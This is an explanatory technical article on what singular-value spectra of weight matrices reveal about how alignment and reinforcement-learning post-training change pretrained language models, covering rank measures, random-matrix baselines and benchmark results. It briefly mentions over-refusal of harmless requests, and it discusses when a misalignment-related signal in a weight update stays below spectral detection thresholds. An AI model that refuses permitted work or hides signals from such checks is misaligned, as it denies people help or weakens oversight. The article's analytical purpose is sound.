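# What weight spectra reveal about how alignment fine-tuning changes a pretrained model

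## Weight matrices, singular values and the two questions

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, up to hundreds of billions of numbers, most of them in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts them to make the model follow instructions, give answers that people prefer or reason better. The part of post-training that aims at human wishes is often called alignment.

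Many developers publish the weights from both rounds of training, so outsiders can compare them. Researchers mostly do this with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and gives each one a strength. The list of strengths, from largest to smallest, is the matrix's spectrum. Researchers want to answer two questions. The first is whether alignment only reweights structure that pretraining already built, without adding capability. The second is whether a spectrum can show that post-training constrained a model too much.

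### The seven matrices and the stages of training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, list the seven matrices in each layer that hold most of the parameters. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices (W_Q and W_K) produce the vectors that are compared to determine how much one token draws on another, the value matrix (W_V) produces the content passed between tokens, and the output matrix (W_O) maps the result back into the model's common vector space. In the feed-forward part, the up matrix widens the vector, the gate matrix controls how much of each widened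 entry gets through, and the down matrix narrows the vector again. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, counts 168 such matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters; the larger Qwen3-8B has 252.

Pretraining fits all of a model's weight matrices to one task, predicting the next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that task but trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. This is a form of distillation when a stronger model wrote the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measuring both against a reference model, according to the loss given in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal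 and colleagues).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, a score approximates human preference, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the score with a mechanical check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests. Both methods can reward only answers the model produces, and much of the dispute about whether training creates new capabilities concerns that limit.

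### Singular values, and two ways of comparing

A weight matrix W takes an input vector and returns an output vector. The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, breaks W into singular directions, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. W takes the part of the input that lies along each input direction, multiplies it by the singular value, and outputs it along the paired output direction. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

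The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) maps the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, to (10, 0). It maps (−0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1 and is at right angles to the first input, to (0, 5). The two outputs are at right angles too, so their lengths, 10 and 5, are the singular values. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two inputs, and its output is the sum of (10, 0) and (0, 5) with the same weights.

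After fine-tuning, a researcher can decompose W again and compare the two decompositions, or decompose the update ΔW, which is the new matrix minus the old one. The two methods give different information. Suppose training adds an update with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Its singular values are 1 and 0, and it lies along the strongest direction of W. The update only reweights W's existing directions, so the singular values of W change from 10 and 5 to 11 and 5 and no direction moves.

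Suppose training adds rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0) instead. The update again has singular values 1 and 0, but it sends the weaker input direction to the output of the stronger one, a connection that W did not have. The new spectrum of W is 10.07 and 4.97, a change of less than 1%, while the input directions turn by about 8 degrees and the output directions by about 4. Someone looking only at the spectrum of ΔW could not tell the two updates apart, and would hardly notice the second from the spectrum of W alone. Using the singular directions of the pretrained matrix as coordinates for the update shows the difference.

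Subtraction also requires the right base checkpoint. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, but 0.995 with a checkpoint from the middle of training. By one common measure of rank, the difference between the SFT version and the main release still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update.

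### Three claims inside one

"Alignment only reweights what is there" is too loose to test as it stands. It contains two claims about weights and one about behaviour:

- The singular values or singular directions of W hardly change.
- The update ΔW is small, or low-rank, meaning that it uses few independent directions.
- The base model could already do the task, if one sampled its answers often enough.

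He and Cao offer the most direct evidence that post-training leaves the pretrained structure unchanged. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an instruction-tuned descendant and a distilled one, and found that the main singular values had all scaled by nearly the same factor, while the input and output directions had undergone nearly the same rotation. They conclude that post-training rotates a structure built in pretraining. However, any complete set of directions for a square matrix is a rotation of any other, apart from a possible reflection, so the evidence lies only in how far the directions turned and how closely the two rotations agree.

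The low-rank claim is related to a practical method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only an update of small fixed rank. Altaf connects rank to alignment by reasoning that if alignment mostly teaches style, one might expect it to make a small, structured change to the weights. Real updates have full rank in the strict sense, so the argument depends on less strict measures of rank and on their values for a random matrix.

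Neither property of the weights is enough to establish what a model can do. A small update might let a model combine two skills for the first time, and a large one might leave its abilities unchanged.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea behind these claims is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In its standard statement, from Zhou and colleagues in 2023, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and alignment then teaches it which kinds of format to use when answering people. They had turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. Other groups came close to such results by changing very few parameters, or by writing a good prompt and changing none. Raghavendra and colleagues objected in 2024 that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning data, which is odd if the model already had the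 ability after pretraining.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute the dispute to missing definitions. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that, given a model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that this program is short for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so they built programs from compressed training data, adapters and prompts, whose lengths are upper bounds on the minimum.

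On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model needs very little added information to reach a good score, though reaching its best score may take far more. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space its own weights take up at 16 bits each. Post-trained models gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. This difference may be partly due to the post-training data, which included the training sets of the two main test tasks.

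Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text, but not for the model as a whole. Post-training changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model uses a text when processing the question that follows it. These changes went beyond format and affected the quality of the model's judgement.

### Could the base model already do it?

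Researchers usually test the behavioural claim with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They draw N answers, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the value is 1 − (1−p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, the trained model should score higher than the pretrained model at k = 1 but lose that advantage as k grows.

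Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in maths, code and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with their RLVR-trained versions and then passed them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guessing explained little or none of this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25. Distillation did widen the range of solvable problems, since the student learned from a stronger teacher's reasoning.

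Later experiments support this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how little needs to change. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 competition problems and substituted the trained model's most likely token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, against 19.3% for the trained model. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities under the same length limit brought no consistent gain on these problems, so the improvement depended on tokens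 the base model did not rank first.

A model may learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k curve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a problem solved in one of eight training attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, which is effectively 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it does make the answers more alike. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

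Tool use may be another exception. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the starting model solved 77 of 100, the SFT model 73 and the reinforcement-learning model 81. Reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one relative to the starting model. This is a small margin, given that the same training gained three problems and lost three on maths questions, where it had no net effect.

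Changing the training itself gives firmer results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) extended the range of problems a model can solve by giving it small amounts of teacher guidance on examples slightly too hard for it. In a controlled setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) showed that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

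By November 2026 the debate had moved from whether reinforcement learning creates capability to when it does. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of digits and then tested them on sequences of both. All three performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test sequences. Reinforcement learning made no difference for two of them. The third, Gemma-3-1B, had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once before reinforcement learning, which raised its pass@1 from zero to 48%. A hundred worked sequences were enough to change the result for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had not improved. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45% and its pass@64 from 18% to 48%.

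These are toy tasks, but they make the conflicting results easier to reconcile. Training amplifies whole solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and when only the parts exist, it can assemble them if some attempt earns a reward. Li and Liu (2026) note in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a language model gives some probability to almost any string, so saying a solution is "already there" means little without specifying how many attempts the model gets.

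### Three senses of over-constrained training

The question about excessive constraint hides a similar ambiguity, because the phrase covers three faults.

Fine-tuning can fit a model too narrowly to its training data. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of maths problems. After the fifth pass, success on those problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on problems outside the set stayed at about 72%.

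The KL penalty can also hold the model too close to its starting point. RLHF and some RLVR methods maximise the reward minus this penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. Li and Liu derive that, at the optimum, the probability of an answer y is proportional to p₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where p₀ is its original probability and R its reward. Suppose the right answer starts at 0.1% and has a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0. The right answer's probability then rises to about 96% with β = 0.1, but only to 0.27% with β = 1.

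With a weak KL penalty, the model may lose abilities it had before. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore makes the penalty depend on whether answers are correct, instead of applying it to the whole distribution. A penalty also doesn't reliably keep answers varied. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

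Finally, training can restrict behaviour too far. A model may refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Its answers may also become less diverse. In 16 answers to the same competition problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model used 15.6 different openings on average, while their trained model used 3.2. Diversity can keep falling after accuracy has almost stopped improving. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, Chen and colleagues' model gained 0.4 points of pass@1 on two harder benchmarks but lost 4.6 points of pass@256.

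## What the mathematics allows one to infer from a spectrum

Claims that an update is small, low-rank or built from existing directions are based on a few numbers computed from singular values and singular directions. The same numbers can be computed for a random matrix for comparison, and a few theorems limit how much an update of a given size can change them. A figure such as "97% of full rank" is almost meaningless without these baselines and limits.

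### Five measures of rank

An m×n matrix has r singular values, where r is the smaller of m and n. Its rank in the strict sense is the number of them that are not zero. Training almost never produces an exact zero, so researchers use softer measures. Write σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ for the singular values. The matrix's energy is the sum of their squares, which also equals the sum of the squared entries, and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is the share of energy in direction i. Altaf compares five measures:

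- The threshold count is the number of singular values that reach some fraction of the largest, usually 1%.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions, taken from the strongest down, that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ. The exponent is the entropy of the shares qᵢ, which is highest when all singular values are equal.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ².
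- The stable rank is the energy divided by σ₁², or 1/p₁.

Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes none of the five measures. For a matrix with 100 equal singular values and no others, the 90% energy rank is 90 and the other four measures are all 100. The measures diverge when the singular values are unequal. For example, a 1,000×1,000 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1 has an energy of 100 + 999 = 1,099, and the top direction holds 9% of it.

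| Measure | One value of 10, 999 values of 1 | Random 1,000×1,000 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1%) | 1,000 | about 987 |
| Effective rank | 986 | about 805 |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | about 510 |
| Participation ratio | 110 | about 500 |
| Stable rank | 11 | about 250 |

This matrix is more spread out than noise when measured by the threshold count, the effective rank or the energy rank, but far more concentrated than noise when measured by the participation ratio or the stable rank. Both descriptions are correct because the matrix has one strong direction above a very even tail.

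The disagreement follows from a formula that covers several of the measures at once, the Rényi family:

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

The order α controls how much the strongest directions count. At order 0, every nonzero direction counts once, which gives 1,000 for the example. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the exponential of the ordinary entropy of the energy shares, which is 723. Order 2 gives the participation ratio, 110. As α grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the result is the stable rank, 11. The threshold count is order 0 with a cutoff. The effective rank is similar to these measures but uses singular values instead of their squares, so weak directions count for more.

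R_α never increases with α, so the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio for any matrix, and finding it lower tells us nothing about training. The distance of each measure from its value for noise can be informative, and Altaf reports the measures this way.

The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. In the example, raising the cutoff from 10% to 11% of the largest singular value reduces the count from 1,000 to 1. Real updates are less extreme, but when Altaf moved the cutoff from 1% to 10%, the gap between an SFT update and noise still grew from 2% to 18%.

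### The spectrum of a random matrix

Even in a random matrix, some directions are stronger than others by chance, so the singular values differ. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes their spread for a large m×n matrix whose entries are independent, with mean zero and the same variance s². The entries do not have to be normally distributed. The singular values fill the range from s|√m − √n| to s(√m + √n), and almost none fall outside it.

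The law also gives the density of singular values within that range. Let c be the smaller dimension divided by the larger, and measure singular values in units of s times the square root of the larger dimension. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, give the density at x as

f(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx), for x between 1 − √c and 1 + √c.

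For a square matrix, c = 1 and the formula reduces to √(4 − x²)/π, a curve that is level at x = 0 and falls to zero at x = 2. Many singular values of a square noise matrix are therefore small, so its 90% energy rank is only about half of full rank.

The stable rank of noise follows in one step. The energy is the sum of mn squared entries, or about mns², and the largest singular value is about s(√m + √n). Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives

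stable rank of noise ≈ mn/(√m + √n)².

The stable rank of an m×n noise matrix is about mn/(√m + √n)². For a 4096×4096 matrix, this is 4096²/128² = 1,024, a quarter of full rank. For a 4096×11008 matrix, a common shape in the feed-forward layers of models with seven or eight billion parameters, it is about 1,580, or 0.39 of full rank. The participation ratio of noise is 1/(1 + c) of full rank, where c is the ratio of the smaller dimension to the larger. This gives 0.50 and 0.73 for the same two shapes.

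The formula is accurate for matrices of the sizes found in real models. Altaf took the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is pure noise, and compared its stable rank with the prediction. For the 896×896 matrices, the formula gives 0.250 of full rank, and the measured values were 0.252 and 0.251. For the 128×896 key and value matrices, it gives 0.527, and the measured values were 0.536 and 0.535. In that model, a stable rank of 0.25 of full rank would be ordinary noise in an 896×896 query matrix but a clear sign of concentration in a key matrix. An average over matrices of different shapes therefore needs a baseline averaged over the same shapes.

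The upper edge is sharp too. In a finite matrix, the largest singular value of noise fluctuates slightly around this edge, and *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) corrects for the fluctuation. For a 4096×4096 matrix, allowing for all but the largest 10% of fluctuations raises the square of the edge by only about 0.1%.

The law's weak point is its assumption that a matrix's entries are independent and have equal variance. Trained weight matrices violate this assumption badly, and their largest eigenvalues often look more like a power law. In *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) therefore applies the law to the update ΔW instead of W, arguing that the update is smaller and less structured. Gupta also proposes randomly shuffling the update's entries and recomputing the spectrum to get a baseline that assumes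 nothing about how the entries are distributed. Shuffling keeps every value but destroys any pattern in how they are arranged.

Even a correct baseline is a weak test, because the difference between two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints, described above, passed it as easily as a real fine-tuning update did.

### How far an update can move the singular values

Some studies measure the spectrum of the whole matrix W before and after training. Weyl's inequality limits what they can find. For every k,

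|σₖ(W + ΔW) − σₖ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW).

No singular value of W can move further than the largest singular value of the update.

Suppose that W is a 4096×4096 matrix whose stable rank is 0.15 of full rank, or 614. Its largest singular value is F/√614, or about 0.040F, where F is its Frobenius norm (the square root of its energy). A random update with a Frobenius norm of 0.05F has a stable rank of 1,024, so its largest singular value is 0.05F/32, or about 0.0016F. Adding this update to W can therefore change W's largest singular value by at most about 4%.

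σ₁ would actually move much less, because to a first approximation it changes only by the part of the update along W's top singular direction. For a random update, that part is typically about as large as one entry of the update, which here is 0.03% of σ₁.

If an update of the same size had all its energy in one direction, its largest singular value would be 0.05F, more than W's own largest singular value, σ₁. Adding it along W's top direction would more than double σ₁. A σ₁ that barely changes therefore rules out a large update concentrated in that direction, but a diffuse update of moderate size would also leave σ₁ nearly unchanged.

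The inequality is much looser for weak directions, because the limit is the same absolute amount for every singular value. In the example, 0.0016F is 4% of the largest singular value but 10% of a typical one (F/64), and it can exceed the smallest ones. The effective rank of W depends on weak directions as well as strong ones. Altaf concludes that the inequality alone is not enough to determine how far a measure of W might move, so he compares each real update with a random one of the same size.

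To follow a whole spectrum with one number, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a normalised singular-value drift:

‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖₂ / ‖σ(W₀)‖₂

W₀ and W₊ are the weight matrices before and after training, and σ(W) is the vector of singular values of W. The drift is ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖₂/‖W₀‖_F, the size of the change in the singular values relative to the Frobenius norm of W₀. By a companion to Weyl's inequality, the drift is at most ‖ΔW‖_F/‖W₀‖_F, the relative size of the update ΔW = W₊ − W₀. An update with 1% of the norm of W₀ therefore cannot produce a drift above 1%, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

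This makes the ratio of drift to update size more useful than the drift alone. The two small updates added earlier to the matrix with singular values 10 and 5 both had a norm of 1, or 8.9% of the matrix's norm. The update that strengthened an existing direction caused a drift of 8.9%, the maximum possible for an update of that size. The update that sent the weaker input direction to the stronger output direction caused a drift of 0.7%.

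Zhu and colleagues use these bounds to explain why reinforcement learning, which they say takes small steps, leaves the spectrum nearly intact. But the bounds depend only on the size of the update, so they apply equally to a small SFT update or a small random one. Any difference between kinds of training therefore has to be established by measurement.

### How far the directions can turn

Singular directions are harder to compare than singular values. When two singular values are close, a tiny update can mix their directions completely. In the extreme case, the identity matrix, all singular values equal 1, so any full set of perpendicular directions is equally valid. Researchers therefore usually compare the spaces spanned by the top k directions rather than individual directions.

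The angles between two such spaces are called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen. Two planes in a room that cross at 30 degrees share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. To compute the angles for a weight matrix, one puts the top k output directions before training in the columns of a matrix U₀ and those after training in the columns of U₊. The singular values of U₀ᵀU₊ are the cosines of the k angles. The same calculation on the input directions gives a second set of angles.

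Papers summarize these angles differently. Zhu and colleagues plot the individual angles and report the largest, while Gupta takes the square root of the sum of the squared angles. Altaf averages the squared cosines, which gives 1 for identical spaces and k/m for two random k-dimensional spaces in m dimensions, so k/m is the chance baseline for an overlap. With k = 16 and m = 4,096, the baseline is 0.4%, and an overlap of 10% between two updates would be far above chance. With k = 2,048, the baseline is 50%. Once k exceeds half of m, the two spaces must share at least 2k − m dimensions, so some principal angles are zero however different the matrices are.

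Wedin's theorem, which Zhu and colleagues also use, limits the rotation. For a small update, the sine of the largest principal angle between the top-k spaces is at most about

σ₁(ΔW) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where the denominator is the gap in the original spectrum just below the k-th singular value. In the two-by-two example the gap was 5 and the update's largest singular value was 1. The limit is thus a sine of 0.2, or 11.5 degrees, and the directions actually turned by about 8 and 4 degrees.

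Large weight matrices rarely have such gaps. The 4096×4096 matrix used above has 4,096 singular values between zero and 0.040F, so the average gap is about 0.00001F. The random update's largest singular value is roughly 160 times that gap. For most choices of k, the theorem therefore gives no useful bound on how far the directions turn, and a random update could turn the weak ones a long way. Turning in a few strong, well-separated directions is reasonable evidence that training changed something there, but turning in the weak directions means little until someone has measured how far a random update of the same size turns them.

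### When one direction stands out from noise

If an update consists of noise plus one meaningful direction, how strong must that direction be to be visible in the spectrum? Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) answered this for a closely related problem in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They considered M samples of N variables, with a true variance of 1 in all but a few directions, and let M and N grow with M/N fixed at γ². The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, which are squared singular values up to a constant, fill a Marchenko–Pastur range whose upper edge is (1 + 1/γ)².

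Baik and colleagues found a sharp transition. If the true variance in the special direction is at most 1 + 1/γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge, as it would without that direction. Above that value, it separates from the rest. With as many samples as variables, separation requires the special direction to have more than twice the variance of the others. At a variance of 3, the largest eigenvalue settles at 4.5, compared with an edge of 4. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same critical value for real data.

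Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi analyze the case relevant to weight updates, a real rectangular noise matrix plus a fixed number of planted directions. They scale the noise so that each entry has variance 1 divided by the larger dimension. A planted direction with singular value θ then separates from the noise when θ > c^(1/4), where c is the smaller dimension divided by the larger. Under this scaling, the energy of the noise (the sum of its squared singular values) equals the smaller dimension, so a direction in an m×n matrix separates once its energy θ² exceeds 1/√(mn) of the noise energy. This fraction is 1/4096 for a 4096×4096 update, which is the average share of a single noise direction, and about 1/6715 for a 4096×11008 update.

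This is a remarkably low threshold. In the square case the planted direction has a singular value of 1 when it reaches the threshold, while the strongest noise direction has a singular value of 2. It can emerge although it is weaker because noise adds to it. Above the threshold, the top singular value of the combined matrix settles at

√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ,

which for a square matrix is θ + 1/θ. The direction that one recovers from the spectrum also begins to point the right way. In the square case its squared cosine with the planted direction is 1 − 1/θ².

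With θ = 2 in a 4096×4096 matrix, the planted direction has about 0.1% as much energy as the noise. The top singular value is 2.5, a quarter above the edge, and the squared cosine is 0.75. The stable rank of the whole matrix falls by more than a third, from 1,024 to 656, while the 90% energy rank hardly changes. A low stable rank may therefore provide very little information about the rest of an update.

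The formulas are derived for infinitely large matrices, but they also work for small ones. Nishikawa and colleagues planted directions with strengths 3 and 2 in 100×200 noise matrices and averaged the results over 100 draws. The squared cosines were 0.940 and 0.859, compared with predictions of 0.939 and 0.860.

Below the threshold, the direction is still in the matrix and can affect the model, but it produces no outlier at the top of the spectrum. Gupta uses this to show that whether a signal of a given energy is visible depends on how many directions it is spread over. In a square 4096×4096 update, a signal with 16/4096 (0.4%) of the noise energy stands out clearly when it occupies one direction but produces no outlier when spread evenly over 16 or more. In an 11008×4096 feed-forward matrix, the limit is 26 directions. The theorem assumes that the number of planted directions stays fixed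 as the matrix grows, so it does not cover a signal spread over hundreds of directions, which would change the shape of the whole spectrum.

The threshold also depends on the kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi work out the case of a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. Any planted direction, however weak, then shows up in the spectrum. For example, a direction with strength 0.1 moves the top singular value to 1.05. A threshold above zero exists only if the density of singular values falls to zero at the edge, as it does in the Marchenko–Pastur law.

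In practice, one also has to estimate the noise level from the same spectrum that contains the signal. Gupta recommends fitting it to the median eigenvalue, because a few strong directions would inflate an estimate based on total energy. The result can depend on the method. When Nishikawa and colleagues fitted the first layer of a small image classifier with two standard methods, one put 226 of its 1,024 singular values above the noise and the other put 260. An outlier shows only that the matrix is not pure noise. Gupta points out that a few coordinates with unusually large values can create an outlier unrelated to the behaviour that training was meant to instil.

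### Equal spectra, different functions

Every measure of rank described here uses only the singular values, so it does not depend on which inputs connect to which outputs. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1) turns the input (x, y) into (2x, y). Swapping the two outputs gives a new matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, 2x). Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1, so each of the five rank measures has the same value for both, even though the matrices compute different functions.

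Altaf demonstrated this with Qwen3-0.6B. The pretrained model answered 59.5% of the GSM8K maths problems correctly, and the post-trained instruct model answered 64.5% with its own prompt format. Altaf then gave the pretrained model an update with the same singular values as the real one in every matrix but with random directions, and its score fell to 5.8%.

Different spectra can also belong to the same function. Doubling a model's value matrices and halving its output matrices changes both sets of singular values, but the two changes cancel and the model behaves as before, provided the value step has no separate bias term. The singular directions can also change without affecting the function, as when Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices of some layers. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own starting point avoids much of this ambiguity, since training begins from one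 particular set of matrices, but it does not give the spectrum of a single matrix a fixed meaning.

### When every update fits the pretrained frame

Using directions as well as singular values solves the first problem but opens the way to another mistake. Let W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ be the pretrained matrix. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, write the update in the coordinates of its singular directions:

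P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The diagonal entries of P change the strengths of existing directions. An off-diagonal entry in row i and column j connects the j-th input direction to the i-th output direction. Any part of ΔW that P cannot express lies outside the pretrained frame. The energies of these three parts add up to the energy of ΔW. In the two-by-two example, P has a single 1, which is on the diagonal for the update that only strengthened a direction and off the diagonal for the update that made a new connection.

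When a pretrained weight matrix is square and has full rank, every possible update lies entirely inside the frame, so lying inside it is not evidence that an update reuses what pretraining built. A 4096×4096 matrix of full rank has 4,096 perpendicular input directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so they form a complete coordinate system, and so do the output directions. Any matrix of that shape therefore equals U₀PV₀ᵀ for some P, including pure noise and the update from an unrelated task. Qi and colleagues note that the part outside the frame vanishes for square matrices.

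Rectangular matrices can mislead in the opposite way. A 4096×11008 matrix has 4,096 input directions in a space of 11,008 dimensions, so a random update has on average 37% of its energy inside the frame and 63% outside. For the 128×896 key matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share outside would be 86%. A large share outside the frame is therefore expected by chance and does not show that training created new directions.

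The diagonal's share of an update's energy also needs a baseline. In a random 4096×4096 update, the diagonal holds 1/4096 of the energy, or about 0.02%. If it held 1% in a real update, that share would be small but still about 40 times what noise would produce.

The claim that training reuses pretrained structure becomes testable once one specifies particular directions. For example, one can measure what fraction of an update's energy connects the 100 strongest input directions of a 4096×4096 matrix to its 100 strongest output directions. For a random update, this fraction is 0.06%.

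## Released models compared before and after post-training

Studies that compare a model's weights before and after post-training seem to disagree about how the singular values change. He and Cao found that post-training multiplied nearly all singular values by the same factor. A study of LLaMA3-8B found that only the largest grew, and a study of smaller language models and vision models found that most hardly changed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the updates and in what each measure can detect.

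### Near-uniform scaling

He and Cao compared each of four base models with the original developer's instruction-tuned version and with a reasoning version that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its large model R1. They divided each singular value after training by the value of the same rank before training. The table gives the average ratio over all layers for the largest 90% of singular values.

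| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all seven matrix types | Distilled, W_O | Distilled, other six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.902–0.908 | 1.355 | 0.951–0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.902–0.910 | 1.380 | 0.974–0.985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 1.411 | 0.990–1.004 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 1.395 | 0.986–0.994 |

The factors vary little around these averages. In the instruction-tuned versions, the standard deviation is at most 0.011, and in the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it is 0.0003. The results are very different for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have the same architecture but different pretraining. The average factors between them ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, with standard deviations of up to 0.17.

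However, "uniform scaling" covers changes of very different sizes. The singular values of Qwen2.5-14B fell by only 0.1%, while those of the two Qwen maths models fell by nearly 10% in every type of matrix. Such even shrinkage could come from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by the same tiny fraction at each step, rather than from anything the models learned. He and Cao do not test for this.

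The attention output matrix W_O grew by 36% to 41% in all four distilled models, while the other matrices changed little. He and Cao treat this growth as a mark of reasoning models. They suggest that it concentrates the model's confidence on a few tokens and makes the model less likely to end an answer early. But DeepSeek made all four models, so the cause could equally be something in its training setup.

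They interpret the scaling in general as a change in temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. Attention scores are products of query and key vectors, so multiplying both W_Q and W_K by α multiplies the scores by α², which has the same effect as a temperature of 1/α². The measured factors give a temperature of 1.21 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which would spread its attention somewhat more evenly, but only 1.01 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even the larger figure is uncertain because the normalisation layers, which set the size of the inputs to W_Q and W_K, also changed scale, by amounts that differed from layer to layer.

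To test whether the exact singular values matter, He and Cao kept the post-trained model's singular vectors but replaced its singular values with the base model's, multiplied by one rounded factor per matrix type (0.9, 1.0 or 1.4). Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's score rose from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500. The exact post-trained singular values evidently contributed little to these scores.

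It did affect some distilled models. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 62.7% to 72.3%, while its average answer shrank from 729 to 451 tokens. Because the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, the gain may only mean that more answers finished within the limit.

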